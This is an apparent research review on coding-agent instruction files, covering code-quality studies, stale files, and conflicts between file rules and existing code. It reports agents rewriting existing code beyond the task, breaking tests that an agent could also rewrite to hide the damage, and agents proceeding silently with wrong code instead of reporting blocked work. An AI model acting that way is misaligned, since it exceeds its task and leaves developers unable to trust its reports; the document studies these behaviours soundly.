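### Four levels of configuration

The paper sorts repositories into four levels according to the files a team has committed for its AI tools:

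- Level 1: no such files.
- Level 2: files that give an agent context, such as behavioural rules, coding standards, architecture documents or tool settings.
- Level 3: reusable capabilities, such as named agents with set roles, packaged commands and how-to guides.
- Level 4: workflows in which several agents pass work to one another, or logs of agents' runs.

A repository's level is the highest at which it has at least one file, so a CLAUDE.md alone puts a project at Level 2.

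Denisov-Blanch and colleagues built an automatic classifier using 441 private repositories from 27 companies. It searches for file names that 12 AI tools use, such as `.cursorrules`, and takes each file's type from the tool's naming convention where it can. Otherwise it compares the file's path and text with a short description of each type, using a model that converts similar texts into similar lists of numbers. It placed 294 repositories at Level 1, 109 at Level 2, 38 at Level 3 and none at Level 4. Teams seem to add the levels in order, since about nine in ten Level 3 repositories also had Level 2 files.

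To check the classifier, three people labelled 195 files from 35 open-source repositories without seeing its answers. They often disagreed about a file's type, and the classifier matched their labels on 82% of the files with a usable label. But many of its mistakes didn't change a repository's level, and it gave 34 of the 35 repositories the same level as the people did. The main comparison only has to separate Level 1 from the levels above it, which is easier than assigning an exact level. Level 4 is less certain, because the classifier identified none of the three files that people labelled as workflows.

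### How the comparison works

The figures on code quality come from *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* by Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026). They tracked open-source projects monthly up to November 2025 and dated each project's adoption of agents from the first pull request an agent opened. Every adopting project had at least ten stars and at least ten pull requests from agents.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified these projects by their files in November 2025 and repeated the analysis for each group. Their main comparison covers "agent-first" projects, which showed no trace of the AI-enabled editors Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf at any time. Of the 396 agent-first projects they could classify, 214 were at Level 1 and 182 were above it, including 155 at Level 2. Because the definition excludes projects with Cursor or Copilot files, the configured group consists mainly of projects with files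 such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md.

Both papers use a method called difference-in-differences. It estimates the effect of an event by comparing the change in projects that went through it with the change over the same months in similar projects that didn't. This invented example gives a complexity score for three projects:

| Project | Before | Six months later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10% |
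| Agent, no instruction file | 1,000 | 1,650 | 65% |
| Agent and instruction file | 2,000 | 2,640 | 32% |

Without an agent, the project that has no file would presumably have grown by 10% too, to 1,100. It reached 1,650, so the estimated effect of the agent is a 50% increase. By the same reasoning, the project with a file would have reached 2,200, and the estimated effect is 20%. That project was twice as complex from the start, but this doesn't affect the estimates because the method compares only changes.

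The method assumes that, without agents, both groups of projects would have followed the same trend. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups were already diverging before adoption. To make the assumption more plausible, Agarwal and colleagues matched each adopter with up to three projects that used the same programming language and had similar recent activity. The agent-first group had 606 such controls. Because projects adopt agents in different months, the researchers used a statistical model to predict what each adopter's figures would have been without agents, based on data from projects that had not adopted them, including those that later did.

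In the example, 50% and 20% are both estimates of the agent's effect. The difference between them would estimate the file's effect only if the two projects were alike in everything else that affects how a team copes with an agent.

Both main measures of quality come from SonarQube, a program that examines code without running it. Cognitive complexity measures how hard the code is to follow. Each condition or loop adds to the score, and nested ones add more. Static-analysis warnings flag possible faults in reliability, maintainability or security, though some are false alarms. A project could do well on both measures and still have weak tests or unhelpful error messages, and neither measure accounts for the instructions in the project's own file.

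### The results

| Change after adoption | Without configuration (214 projects) | With configuration (182 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% (21% to 92%) | +27% (9% to 47%) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% (7% to 44%) | +14% (0% to 30%) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% (0% to 33%) | +14% (4% to 26%) |
| Commits | +38% (19% to 59%) | +28% (12% to 45%) |
| Lines added | +48% (2% to 115%) | +69% (30% to 119%) |

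The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors. Agents sped up development in both groups. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much without configuration as with it, while duplication rose by nearly the same amount in both groups. The configured projects added more lines of code, so their smaller rise in complexity doesn't seem to result from writing less.

However, the intervals for the two groups overlap substantially, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues don't report a test of the gap between the groups. A rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that chance alone would produce a complexity gap at least this large about 18% of the time, and a warnings gap at least this large about 40% of the time. This calculation treats the two estimates as independent, but they share the same controls, so a proper test might give somewhat stronger results. Even so, the data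 are compatible with no difference between the groups.

The paper's conclusion that the decline in quality occurred "almost entirely" in projects without configuration is also too strong. Complexity rose significantly in configured projects too, by about a quarter.

### Two earlier studies of adoption

Agarwal and colleagues report that projects that adopted agents had, on average, about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity. The 39% is midway between separate estimates of 35% for agent-first projects and 43% for projects that had used an AI-enabled editor before adopting agents, so 35% is the better benchmark. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead use the 39%, treating it as an average that hides the difference between their two groups.

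The 43% rise in complexity is weak evidence against the view that configuration files limit complexity. By November 2025, 91 of the 113 classified projects in that group had these files, a much higher share than among agent-first projects, yet the group's complexity rose more. The evidence is weak because the group is small, the interval is wide (14% to 79%), and the projects were more popular and more active.

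An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 41%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat these figures as another average over teams with and without structured practices, and point out that the configured projects in their own study did better. But He and colleagues identified Cursor users by their committed configuration files, so every adopting project had one. Complexity can therefore rise sharply even with a file in place. In months when developers were still editing those files, complexity and warnings rose even more, which He and colleagues attribute to heavier use of Cursor. The tools were older, however, and most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

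The size of the problem also depends on how researchers measure it. Complexity and warnings are project-wide totals that tend to rise as the code grows, so all three analyses adjust for the number of lines. When He and colleagues used a second model that accounted more fully for growth over time, the rise in complexity shrank to 9% and the effect on warnings disappeared. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) applied difference-in-differences to 151 Java projects and counted faults in how the parts of a program depend on one another, such as circular dependencies. These counts barely changed after the projects adopted AI tools (+1.1%), although the code grew by 12.8%. An instruction file that kept individual functions simple might therefore make little difference to a program's overall structure.

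### Team discipline and other explanations

The timing of the files is the most serious obstacle to a causal reading. Only 3.8% of the configured agent-first projects, about seven of the 182, had committed their first file before the month in which they adopted an agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues justify using the November 2025 files partly by their finding that teams never modified 73.8% of such files after committing them. This suggests that the files stayed in place once they existed, but not that they existed when the agents started work.

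A file added late could bias the result in either direction. If a team writes one because complexity is already rising, a troubled project ends up in the configured group, and the comparison understates any benefit. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues emphasise this direction. But a team that decides to take its agent's code more seriously may write a file, tighten its reviews and simplify old code in the same month. The comparison would then overstate the file's benefit by including the effects of the other changes.

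Differences in team discipline can bias the comparison even if no team changes its habits. Difference-in-differences removes permanent differences in complexity, but not the effect of a long-standing habit that only begins to matter when the agent arrives. For example, two teams might write similar code by hand, though only one has always reviewed changes carefully. Once agents start submitting large amounts of code, the careful team sends back the convoluted parts and the other team merges them. A gap in complexity opens right after adoption, as it would if an instruction file had caused it. If careful teams are also more likely to write such files, the data would look much like those in the paper.

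Some evidence points to that kind of selection. Across all 509 classified adopters, the median configured project had 174 stars and 389 pull requests, compared with 55 and 87 for projects without configuration. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate sample of 1,000 repositories, where 66.2% of the more popular half had instruction files, compared with 50.2% of the less popular half. Popular projects aren't necessarily more disciplined, but they probably have more people available to review changes.

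Agents' work doesn't always get careful review. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), projects merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes and with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% early in its data to about 12% by February 2026. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues didn't measure review, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the files.

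The two groups may also have used different agents. Teams that configure their tools carefully may pay for better models, and the data don't record which model wrote the code. Some tools encourage committed files more than others. In the company sample, repositories that used GitHub Copilot were mostly at Level 1, while those that used Cursor were mostly at Levels 2 and 3. Agarwal and colleagues did record which agent opened each pull request, so a later analysis could at least compare projects that used the same agent.

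Even if configuration did reduce complexity, quality rules might not be the reason. A file of tool settings is enough for Level 2, and the classifier counts every CLAUDE.md as a rules file, even one that contains only build commands. Over half the instruction files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read had nothing on maintainability. A description of the architecture might still lower complexity by helping an agent reuse existing code, but the agent would then be benefiting from information about the project rather than from a quality standard.

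Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also looked for direct signs that the files restrain agents. Across all adopters, duplication rose by 16.0% in repositories without the files and by a statistically insignificant 5.9% in those with them, which would be consistent with rules against repeated code having an effect. They call this weak support, but even that overstates it, because the difference disappears in the agent-first group, where they consider the comparison sound.

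### The researchers' own checks

Before adoption, complexity in the agent-first projects roughly followed the trend the method predicts. Warnings in the projects without configuration were already higher than predicted, so agents may not have caused all of the later rise. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge that the result for warnings is less certain. Agarwal and colleagues had found scattered early differences in both measures.

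Another check combines agent-first and other adopters and estimates each level separately. Complexity rose by 54% at Level 1 and 40% at Level 2, with no detectable rise at Levels 3 and 4, which together contain only 63 projects. Level 2 is the most relevant to a team considering a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and its figure is closer to the one for no configuration here than in the main comparison.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write that warnings follow the same order. However, warnings rose by 16.7% at Level 2 and by 20.0% across all configured projects, so they probably rose more at Levels 3 and 4 than at Level 2. With all adopters combined, the gap in warnings between projects with and without configuration shrinks to 3 percentage points.

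Some Level 1 teams may guide their agents through personal instruction files, wikis or review checklists that the classifier can't detect. If this guidance helps, it probably makes the measured gap too small, because Level 1 looks better than it would with no guidance at all.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues advise teams to commit a rules file and a coding-standards document before they start using an agent or in the first few months. This advice is reasonable because a short file takes little effort to write and would be worthwhile even if it accounted for only a fraction of the gap. But a team can't expect the file to halve the growth in complexity if its reviewers approve whatever the agent submits.

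### Designs that could isolate the file

No one appears to have replicated the split by level yet. A better design would treat the arrival of the file, rather than the agent, as the event. Researchers could take projects that already use agents, find the month each committed its first instruction file, and check whether complexity then grew more slowly than in projects that still had no file. This would fix the problem of late files, but not the problem of teams that change several practices at once.

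*How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for a related study. The researchers will divide each project's history at every change to its instruction file, then measure the complexity, size and interdependence of the code that agents commit before the next change. This would show whether some kinds of edit tend to precede better code. The main analysis excludes commits made before a project's first instruction file, so the study won't measure the effect of having a file at all.

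Denisov-Blanch and colleagues count a placeholder the same as a carefully maintained standard, so the content of the files also needs study. *Toward Instructions-as-Code* (Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found longer files with more sections in projects whose merge rate for agents' pull requests had risen. But a higher merge rate doesn't necessarily mean better code, and the longer files may reflect more disciplined teams.

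Only random assignment would separate the effect of the file from the effect of the team that writes it. Researchers could recruit projects that are about to adopt the same agent and model, then give one group a file of quality rules, another a file with only build commands, and a third no file. Differences between the first two groups would show what the quality rules add. Researchers should assign whole projects to a group instead of adding and removing the file between tasks, because Zhu and colleagues found that agents copy nearby code, so code written with the file would influence later work without it.

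Such a trial would need about 1,800 projects across two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in complexity, if its estimates were as imprecise as those in the existing data. An easier first step would be to run SonarQube on the patches from existing experiments that gave agents the same tasks with and without a file. Those experiments found little or no effect on success, but they didn't compare the complexity of the code. The patches are small and wouldn't show how complexity builds up over months, but the agent and the task would be the same on both sides, and no reviewer would have changed the code.

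## Files that have gone out of date

As a project's code changes, an instruction file that nobody updates gradually stops matching it, but the agent still receives every line as an instruction.

### How common staleness is

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after committing them. The files came from company repositories and included tool settings and agent definitions as well as instruction files. The data cover only about 14 months, so the newest files had little time to change.

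Open-source maintainers seem more active in updating their files. In the collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied, 67% of the Claude Code files and 59% of the Codex files changed in more than one commit. But maintainers can neglect these files even when a project is active. Dos Santos and colleagues found 24 popular projects with a file that had only a single commit. All 24 projects stayed active afterwards, and two of them had more than 1,500 further commits.

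Frequent edits don't necessarily keep a file current, because maintainers mostly add to it. Of the 100 later changes that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read, 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any.

An old line may still be correct, of course. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for lines that had become wrong. They used DOCER, an existing program for checking README files (a project's introduction for human readers), and compared two snapshots of each project:

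1. Extract everything in the current instruction file that looks like a name from the code, such as a function, a constant or a file path.
2. Search for each name in the code as it stood when the instruction file first appeared.
3. Search for it again in today's code.

A name is stale if the first search finds it and the second doesn't. The check discards names that neither search finds, since they probably never referred to the code.

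Treude and Baltes checked a random sample of 356 repositories for stale references and flagged at least one in 82 of them (23.0%), typically only one. In the dagu project, for example, a CLAUDE.md still mentioned a function called `runDAGs` that no longer existed. But of the 18,048 references they could verify, they flagged only 230 (1.27%). One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and judged 32 (64%) to be genuinely stale. Many of the others were ordinary English words that happened to occur in the old code. The check also misses references that developers added after the file's first commit. For both reasons, Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise rate.

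The check can't detect most outdated standards. Suppose a team switches from `print` to `logging` but leaves "Use `print` for progress messages" in its file. The word `print` almost certainly still occurs somewhere in the code, so the reference counts as valid. An instruction like "No tests needed" contains no name to search for.

Better figures exist for file paths. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* tracked 44,732 mentions of files and folders that were correct at first, and about 1 in 100 went stale each month. Developers fixed 61% of the stale ones, usually in the same commit that moved the code. Most of those they didn't fix at once stayed wrong for weeks or months. The paper suggests that developers fix wrong paths because an agent visibly fails when it tries to use one. An outdated standard causes no such failure, so developers probably take longer to correct it, but no one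 has measured how long.

Instruction files go out of date even in well-staffed projects. Xu and Wu describe a case at Supabase, which moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces. For 13 days afterwards, a skill file still listed the dashboard as using React 18 and included an instruction for agents to skip the newer patterns. In the Codex repository, an AGENTS.md file included an instruction for 24 days to update a document that the maintainers had already deleted.

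### What agents do with a stale rule

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to show what agents do when a written standard contradicts working code. The test project had a STYLE.md file with ten rules, and existing modules that broke either four of them or all ten. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the document on every contested decision. In some trials, the document prescribed clearly worse practice than the code, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors, instead of as whole cents. The agents followed it there too, so they weren't just writing sensible code that happened to match the standard.

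A second experiment measured how much a wrong standard costs. It scored 3,385 decisions by whether the agent chose the better of two forms:

| Written standard | Decisions that used the better form |
|---|---|
| Agrees with good existing code | 100% |
| None, only good existing code | 33% |
| Prescribes the worse form | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a team should delete an out-of-date convention file. That follows for their file, in which every contested rule was wrong, but real files usually have good rules too. If each rule works independently, an agent given a file with three stale rules out of ten would produce the better form 70% of the time, compared with 33% if the file were deleted. On these figures, a file is worse than no file only when more than two-thirds of its rules are stale.

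However, the 33% may be specific to this project. Zhu and colleagues' agents almost always copied the existing code when they had no rule. If agents generally do that, a correct line about a convention the code already follows adds little, and every stale line does harm. Either way, the team should delete the stale lines and keep the rest.

Xu and Wu tested the same conflict with CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which the agents' programs load automatically. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules and a passing test suite. The code in each project consistently followed one set of conventions, and the instruction file prescribed the opposite. They then asked Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature that involved four or five of these conventions, such as whether to report progress with `print` or `logging`. The request described only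 what the feature should do.

For each kind of choice, some projects had one option in the instruction file and the other in the code, such as `print` in the file and `logging` in the code, and others had the reverse, so a model's own preference couldn't explain the overall result. Each agent attempted every project twice unchanged and twice with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs in total. The sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply.

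| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex | Codex with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the two agents' choices matched the stale file and 4.2% matched the code. With it, 91.4% matched the code.

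Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict and usually followed the file anyway. In one reply, it said that the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. The main exceptions were choices about money and configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time. One possible reason is that new code has to exchange amounts and settings with the old code, but Xu and Wu didn't test this.

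Codex usually followed the file without comment. In a quarter of its runs it also changed the existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In one project it replaced a defined set of column names with plain strings, so the project's tests could no longer import the set. Xu and Wu restored the original tests before running them, and they failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites. An agent that rewrites an interface can also rewrite its tests, so a developer who relied on the agent's own test run might not have noticed the damage.

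Xu and Wu attribute the file's influence to the instruction hierarchy, but the earlier experiment complicates that explanation. The agents had to open STYLE.md like any ordinary file, so it presumably reached them as tool output, as the code did, yet they followed it every time. The tasks apparently told the agents to reread STYLE.md, which may have given it the authority of an instruction, but Mohammadi and colleagues do not settle the cause.

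### When the rule is ahead of the code

The added sentence works when the code is right and the file is out of date. But a team may also write a rule because it wants to change the code, and then it expects the file and the code to differ.

Suppose two teams with separate billing services both have this line in AGENTS.md: "Raise `ValidationError` when a request is invalid." In both projects, all 12 handlers return an error object instead.

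The first team used to raise exceptions. In the spring it converted every handler to return an error object, so that the app could show customers several errors at once, but it forgot about the line in its instruction file. The second team has always returned error objects. Last month some code failed to check one, and a customer received the same refund twice. The team decided that new handlers should raise an exception and wrote the line. It plans to convert the old ones over the winter.

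A developer on each team now asks an agent to add an endpoint for cancelling subscriptions.

| What the agent does | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the file | Brings back a convention the team dropped | Writes what the team wants |
| Follows the existing code | Writes what the team wants | Adds a thirteenth handler to convert, with the same risk of an unchecked error |
| Rewrites the 12 handlers to match the file | Undoes the spring's work | Starts the migration early, without anyone having planned for the effects |

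The agent sees the same line and the same code in both projects, so a fixed rule about whether to trust the line or the code will be wrong for one of the teams.

Version history could help, because it shows when each line last changed. In the first project, the instruction is older than the handlers that contradict it, and in the second it is newer. These dates aren't fully reliable, because a commit that only reformats the file can make an old rule look recent, and an agent may have copied the old style into a new handler. None of the experiments described here tested whether agents would use history this way.

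Existing code commonly breaks a rule from the day the rule appears, at least when the rule restricts imports. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import code from which other parts or from outside libraries, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day the rule appeared. In 26 of those cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. The automatic checker found only four rules that the code obeyed at first and broke later.

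One project's file forbids Material UI, a library of interface components, and explains that "we are actively removing it". The code contained 132 imports of the library when the rule appeared and 74 at the end of the study. Another project banned a legacy package, but its code contained 21 imports of the package at the start and the same number at the end. Most of the files with broken rules didn't indicate that the rule was a goal.

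When code breaks a rule of this kind, the team probably wants the code to change, but when an instruction file gives a path to a missing folder, the file is probably wrong. Nobody has made a similar count for everyday conventions such as logging or error handling. The balance might differ there, partly because teams naturally use import bans to announce a migration. The researchers also observed each file for a median of only 67 days, which gave rules little time to go out of date.

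Xu and Wu tested each choice in both directions, so in five or six of their projects the file prescribed `logging` while the code used `print`. They treated the file as out of date, but a team that had just decided to migrate to `logging` would have the same file and code. The agents followed the added sentence closely overall, so it would probably have led them to write more `print` calls for that team to replace.

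The difference between a rule and a description explains why. A description becomes false when the code changes, but a rule doesn't become wrong just because the code breaks it. Otherwise, teams could never write rules to correct their own faults. Xu and Wu recommend training models to make this distinction, but developers write both as commands. In effect, "Raise `ValidationError`" was a description for the first team and a rule for the second.

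Whoever writes a line can ask whether the team would correct the line or the code if new code contradicted it. If the team would correct the code, the line is a rule, and the file should make that clear. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* suggests stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The second team could write: "New handlers must raise `ValidationError`. Handlers from before November 2026 return an error object. Don't copy or convert them." Zhu and colleagues' rule, which agents followed reliably, also stated that it took precedence over the existing code. No one has tested whether agents would still follow such a line if the developer's personal file contained Xu and Wu's sentence.

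Quality standards are particularly vulnerable to an instruction to follow existing practice. A team might write "Add or update tests for every change in behaviour" because its code has hardly any tests, but an agent that followed existing practice literally would not write them. The instruction to follow existing practice also applies only to the developer who adds it, so during a migration one person's agent could keep producing the old style while a colleague's produces the new one.

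### When the project outgrows the file

Some lines go out of date without ever contradicting the code. Suppose a developer starts a billing service as a demonstration and writes "This is a prototype. No tests needed." in the instruction file. Six months later, customers are paying through the service, and it still has no tests because the agent has kept following that line.

The file and the code now agree, so a search for names that no longer exist finds nothing, and an agent given Xu and Wu's sentence has no conflict to report. If the agent looks at the code, it finds a project without tests. Only the way people use the software has changed, and the repository may not record that.

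If colleagues had added tests by hand in the meantime, an agent could notice that the code contradicts the instruction. The problem is therefore likely to be worst in projects where agents write nearly everything, since the code they add keeps matching the instruction.

This kind of staleness also happens suddenly. In the earlier cost example, the share of tasks for which the file was wrong grew by one percentage point a month. Here it could go from almost none to almost all on the day of the launch, and each mistake then does more harm because it can reach paying customers. With a review every three months, the outdated line might stay in the file for nearly three months after the launch. It would be safer to tie the line to the launch, either by adding the instruction file to the launch checklist or by writing "No tests needed before version 1.0". An agent can look up a version number,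 although Tsuchida and colleagues' results suggest that it may follow a conditional rule less reliably than a direct one.

A rule can also go out of date when the model changes. According to a survey cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, developers change their rules mainly to correct agents' mistakes. A newer model may not make the same mistakes, and a forceful correction such as "Always handle every possible error" could then lead it to write needless code.

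### Keeping a file current

The available remedies work for different kinds of staleness. This table shows what each one would probably do in the cases above.

| Remedy | Convention the team has dropped | Unfinished migration | Outgrown prototype rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for vanished names | Misses it unless a name has disappeared | No false alarm | Misses it |
| Automatic check of the rule itself | Exposes the mismatch | Works if it allows exceptions | Misses it |
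| Giving existing code precedence | Right result | Wrong result | No effect if there are no tests |
| Report of the conflict after the work | Alerts the developer | Repeats a mismatch the team knows about | Nothing to report |
| Question before the work | Right result | Right result | No conflict to prompt a question |
| Human review of the file | Works if the reviewer spots the line | Lets the team mark the rule as a goal | Works if it happens at launch |

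Anthropic's documentation, as dos Santos and colleagues quote it, advises developers to review their files periodically and remove outdated or conflicting instructions. Xu and Wu point out that someone then has to notice which lines have become wrong, which is hard in a large project. In the data on file paths, developers mostly corrected a path in the commit that made it stale or left it for a long time, which suggests that it is better to check the file when the code changes. For example, when a pull request converts 12 handlers to a new way of reporting errors, the reviewer can check whether AGENTS.md still describes the old one. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues mention a commit in the `rdf4j` project that repaired an unreliable test and updated the file's advice on such tests.

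A team can make later reviews easier by giving each rule a date and a reason, as in "Since November 2026, because of unchecked refund errors". A reviewer could then check whether the reason still applies, and the date would survive any reformatting of the file. These sources don't include a test of dated rules, but adding the date and reason takes little effort.

Automatic checks reduce the need for vigilance. Treude and Baltes note that their two searches can run in continuous integration, the checks a project runs on every proposed change. About a third of the alarms might be false or doubtful, but there would be few alarms overall, since the search produced only 230 across 356 repositories. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* recommends also running a check whenever the instruction file itself changes. It estimates that 56% of the wrong paths were wrong from the start, so a tool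 that looks only for later changes would miss them.

The check for an import migration rule has to allow known exceptions, or it would fail on its first day. The project removing Material UI could accept the 74 remaining imports and reject any new one. An agent that copied an old import would then get an error, whichever source it had trusted. This works only for rules that a program can test.

An agent's reports can reveal conflicts that no check covers, but agents differ greatly in how readily they report them. Claude Code reported nearly every conflict unprompted, while Codex reported almost none. Mohammadi and colleagues found a similar gap when they withheld facts that a task required. Claude Code with an Opus model reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, while Codex with GPT-5 carried on and produced wrong code in all eight. A team that wants reports should therefore ask for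 them explicitly.

Xu and Wu's sentence makes such a request, but it also gives the code precedence, and their experiment doesn't show what either part does alone. A team in the middle of a migration could keep the request and replace the precedence rule with an instruction to leave existing code unchanged. This might prevent the rewrites without favouring the old convention, though it needs testing. Reports are also of limited practical use because they come after the agent has done the work, and a developer who sees the same known mismatch after every task will soon stop reading them.

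Asking the developer before starting work avoids both problems. In the earlier example, a question was worth asking if the chance of applying the wrong standard exceeded about 13%. When the file and the code disagree, and neither the wording nor the history shows which is current, following either one probably carries a higher risk than that. The answer is also more useful than usual, because the developer can correct the line so that the same question doesn't come up in every later task. If the mismatch would otherwise cause just two errors that each waste 15 minutes, a two-minute answer and a short edit would save several times as much time as they take.

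Xu and Wu's agents ran unattended, so nobody could answer a question. In that situation, an agent should probably leave the existing code alone, write the new code in whichever convention seems more likely to be right, and report the choice. A developer can correct one new handler much more easily than 12 rewritten ones.

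## Rules that do not fit the task

An up-to-date file can still be wrong for a particular task, because of either overgeneralization or a task conflict. The difference lies in how whoever wrote the rule would respond to the task. If they would say they never meant the rule to cover it, the rule is overgeneralized, and narrower wording would have solved the problem. If they would say the rule does cover the task but should be broken this once, it is a task conflict, and better wording would have helped only if they had foreseen the task.

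### A script for one log file

Suppose the AGENTS.md of a production billing service requires tests, full error handling and backward compatibility. Some payments timed out last night, and a developer asks for a script to count the timeouts per customer in one log file. They plan to read the result today and delete the script.

Applying every rule in full would be overgeneralization. But the agent shouldn't ignore the file either, because part of each rule's purpose survives.

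| Rule | Whom it protects | What still matters for the script |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | People who change the code later | A quick check of the count against a few lines of the log |
| Full error handling | Customers and the colleague on call | A warning about unreadable lines, since they could make the count wrong |
| Backward compatibility | People whose programs depend on the service | Leaving shared code alone |

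If the developer calls the script "throwaway", the agent should write the short version and skip the tests without asking, even if the developer hasn't mentioned tests. The testing rule exists for code that lasts, and "throwaway" means the script won't be used for long.

If the request doesn't say whether the developer wants a quick script or a lasting tool, the agent has to estimate. In the earlier example, unwanted extra work wasted 5 minutes and a question took 2. Suppose the words "one log file" make the agent 80% sure that the script is for a single use, and that turning a quick script into a lasting tool later would take 6 minutes. Full treatment then wastes 4 minutes on average (80% of 5), while the quick script wastes 1.2 (20% of 6), less than the 2 minutes for a question. Asking becomes better than writing the quick script once the chance that the developer wants a lasting tool exceeds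 one in three. If the agent writes the quick script, it has to list what it left out, or the developer might commit the script believing it meets the team's standards.

This assumes that the agent may treat the testing rule as a default. A team that copies "even if nobody asked" from the sample on the AGENTS.md website has already decided that the agent shouldn't skip tests just because a developer didn't mention them. In that project, the agent should write the tests or ask.

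Scoped rules can settle whether a script needs tests before the developer types anything. If the team limits its strict rules to `src/` and keeps temporary scripts in `scratch/`, the agent can skip tests for those scripts without asking. The root file has to mention `scratch/`, or the agent has no reason to put scripts there. Cursor will still load the strict rules if the agent opens a file in `src/` to learn the log format, so the team is safer naming the covered code in the rule itself, as in "Code in `src/` needs tests". Adding a lenient file to `scratch/` works less well if the root file still requires tests everywhere, because the agent may receive both instructions and have to choose.

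### A lax file and a payment

The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose a repository of internal tools has a current and mostly sensible instruction file: "Keep it simple. No tests unless asked. Minimal error handling." Most of the tools draw charts for staff, but one issues refunds. A developer asks the agent to make the refund tool retry when the bank's server doesn't respond. If the bank processed the first request but its reply got lost, a simple retry will refund the customer twice.

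Whoever wrote the file was thinking of charts, so this is overgeneralization too. The agent should exceed the file's standard here without waiting for permission. It could give each refund a unique identifier so that the bank can recognise a repeat. It could also test that case and mention the extra work in its reply. If it can't find out whether the bank's system recognises repeats, it should ask. With the earlier figures, asking is worthwhile at a 4% risk of building too little, but only above a 40% risk of building too much. An agent should therefore need much less evidence to exceed a lax rule than to relax a strict one.

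### Preferences applied where they don't belong

The closest evidence from coding agents on overgeneralization is partly accidental. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a standing reliability rule that required more than the task did. Three followed the task, but Codex followed the rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The tests were designed to count following the task as correct, and the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, so Codex's choice was defensible.

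*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem more directly, though with letters instead of code. Ten models were given stored profiles of users who liked, for example, jokes or emoji, and then wrote to people such as a tax official or a loan officer. Human annotators had already decided which preferences suited each letter. The models applied between 38% and 86% of the unsuitable ones. For example, one model opened an account of someone's rental history with a joke.

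All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so forgetting wasn't the cause. Models that applied more of the suitable preferences also tended to apply more of the unsuitable ones, and turning on reasoning increased both. If coding agents behave similarly, training them to comply better with instruction files could make overgeneralization worse. The analogy isn't exact, since an unnecessary test is a less obvious mistake than a joke in a letter to a court. Most of these models are also about a year old.

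Benchmarks may encourage agents to apply rules that do not fit the task. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, objects that tests of preferences treat stronger adherence as always better and that none gives credit for correctly declining to apply a preference the agent once held. Yoon and colleagues' benchmark does reward restraint, but tests of coding rules mostly count how often agents comply.

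### Open clashes between a rule and a request

*Harness-IF* is one of those tests, but it also includes a small experiment on contradictory instructions. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, call each place where a coding agent receives instructions a "surface", and distinguish six:

- the agent program's built-in text, which users usually can't edit;
- the system prompt;
- descriptions of the agent's tools;
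- descriptions of its skills;
- project files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md;
- the user's current request.

The researchers wrote a library of 642 short rules, starting from public instruction files and contributor guides. They placed 302 of the rules on the five editable surfaces across 60 coding tasks, each with several user requests. A rule could go only where its usual author might plausibly write it. For instance, a rule about naming branches could go in a project file or the system prompt, but not in a tool description. If several surfaces were suitable, the researchers picked one at random and adjusted the wording to match.

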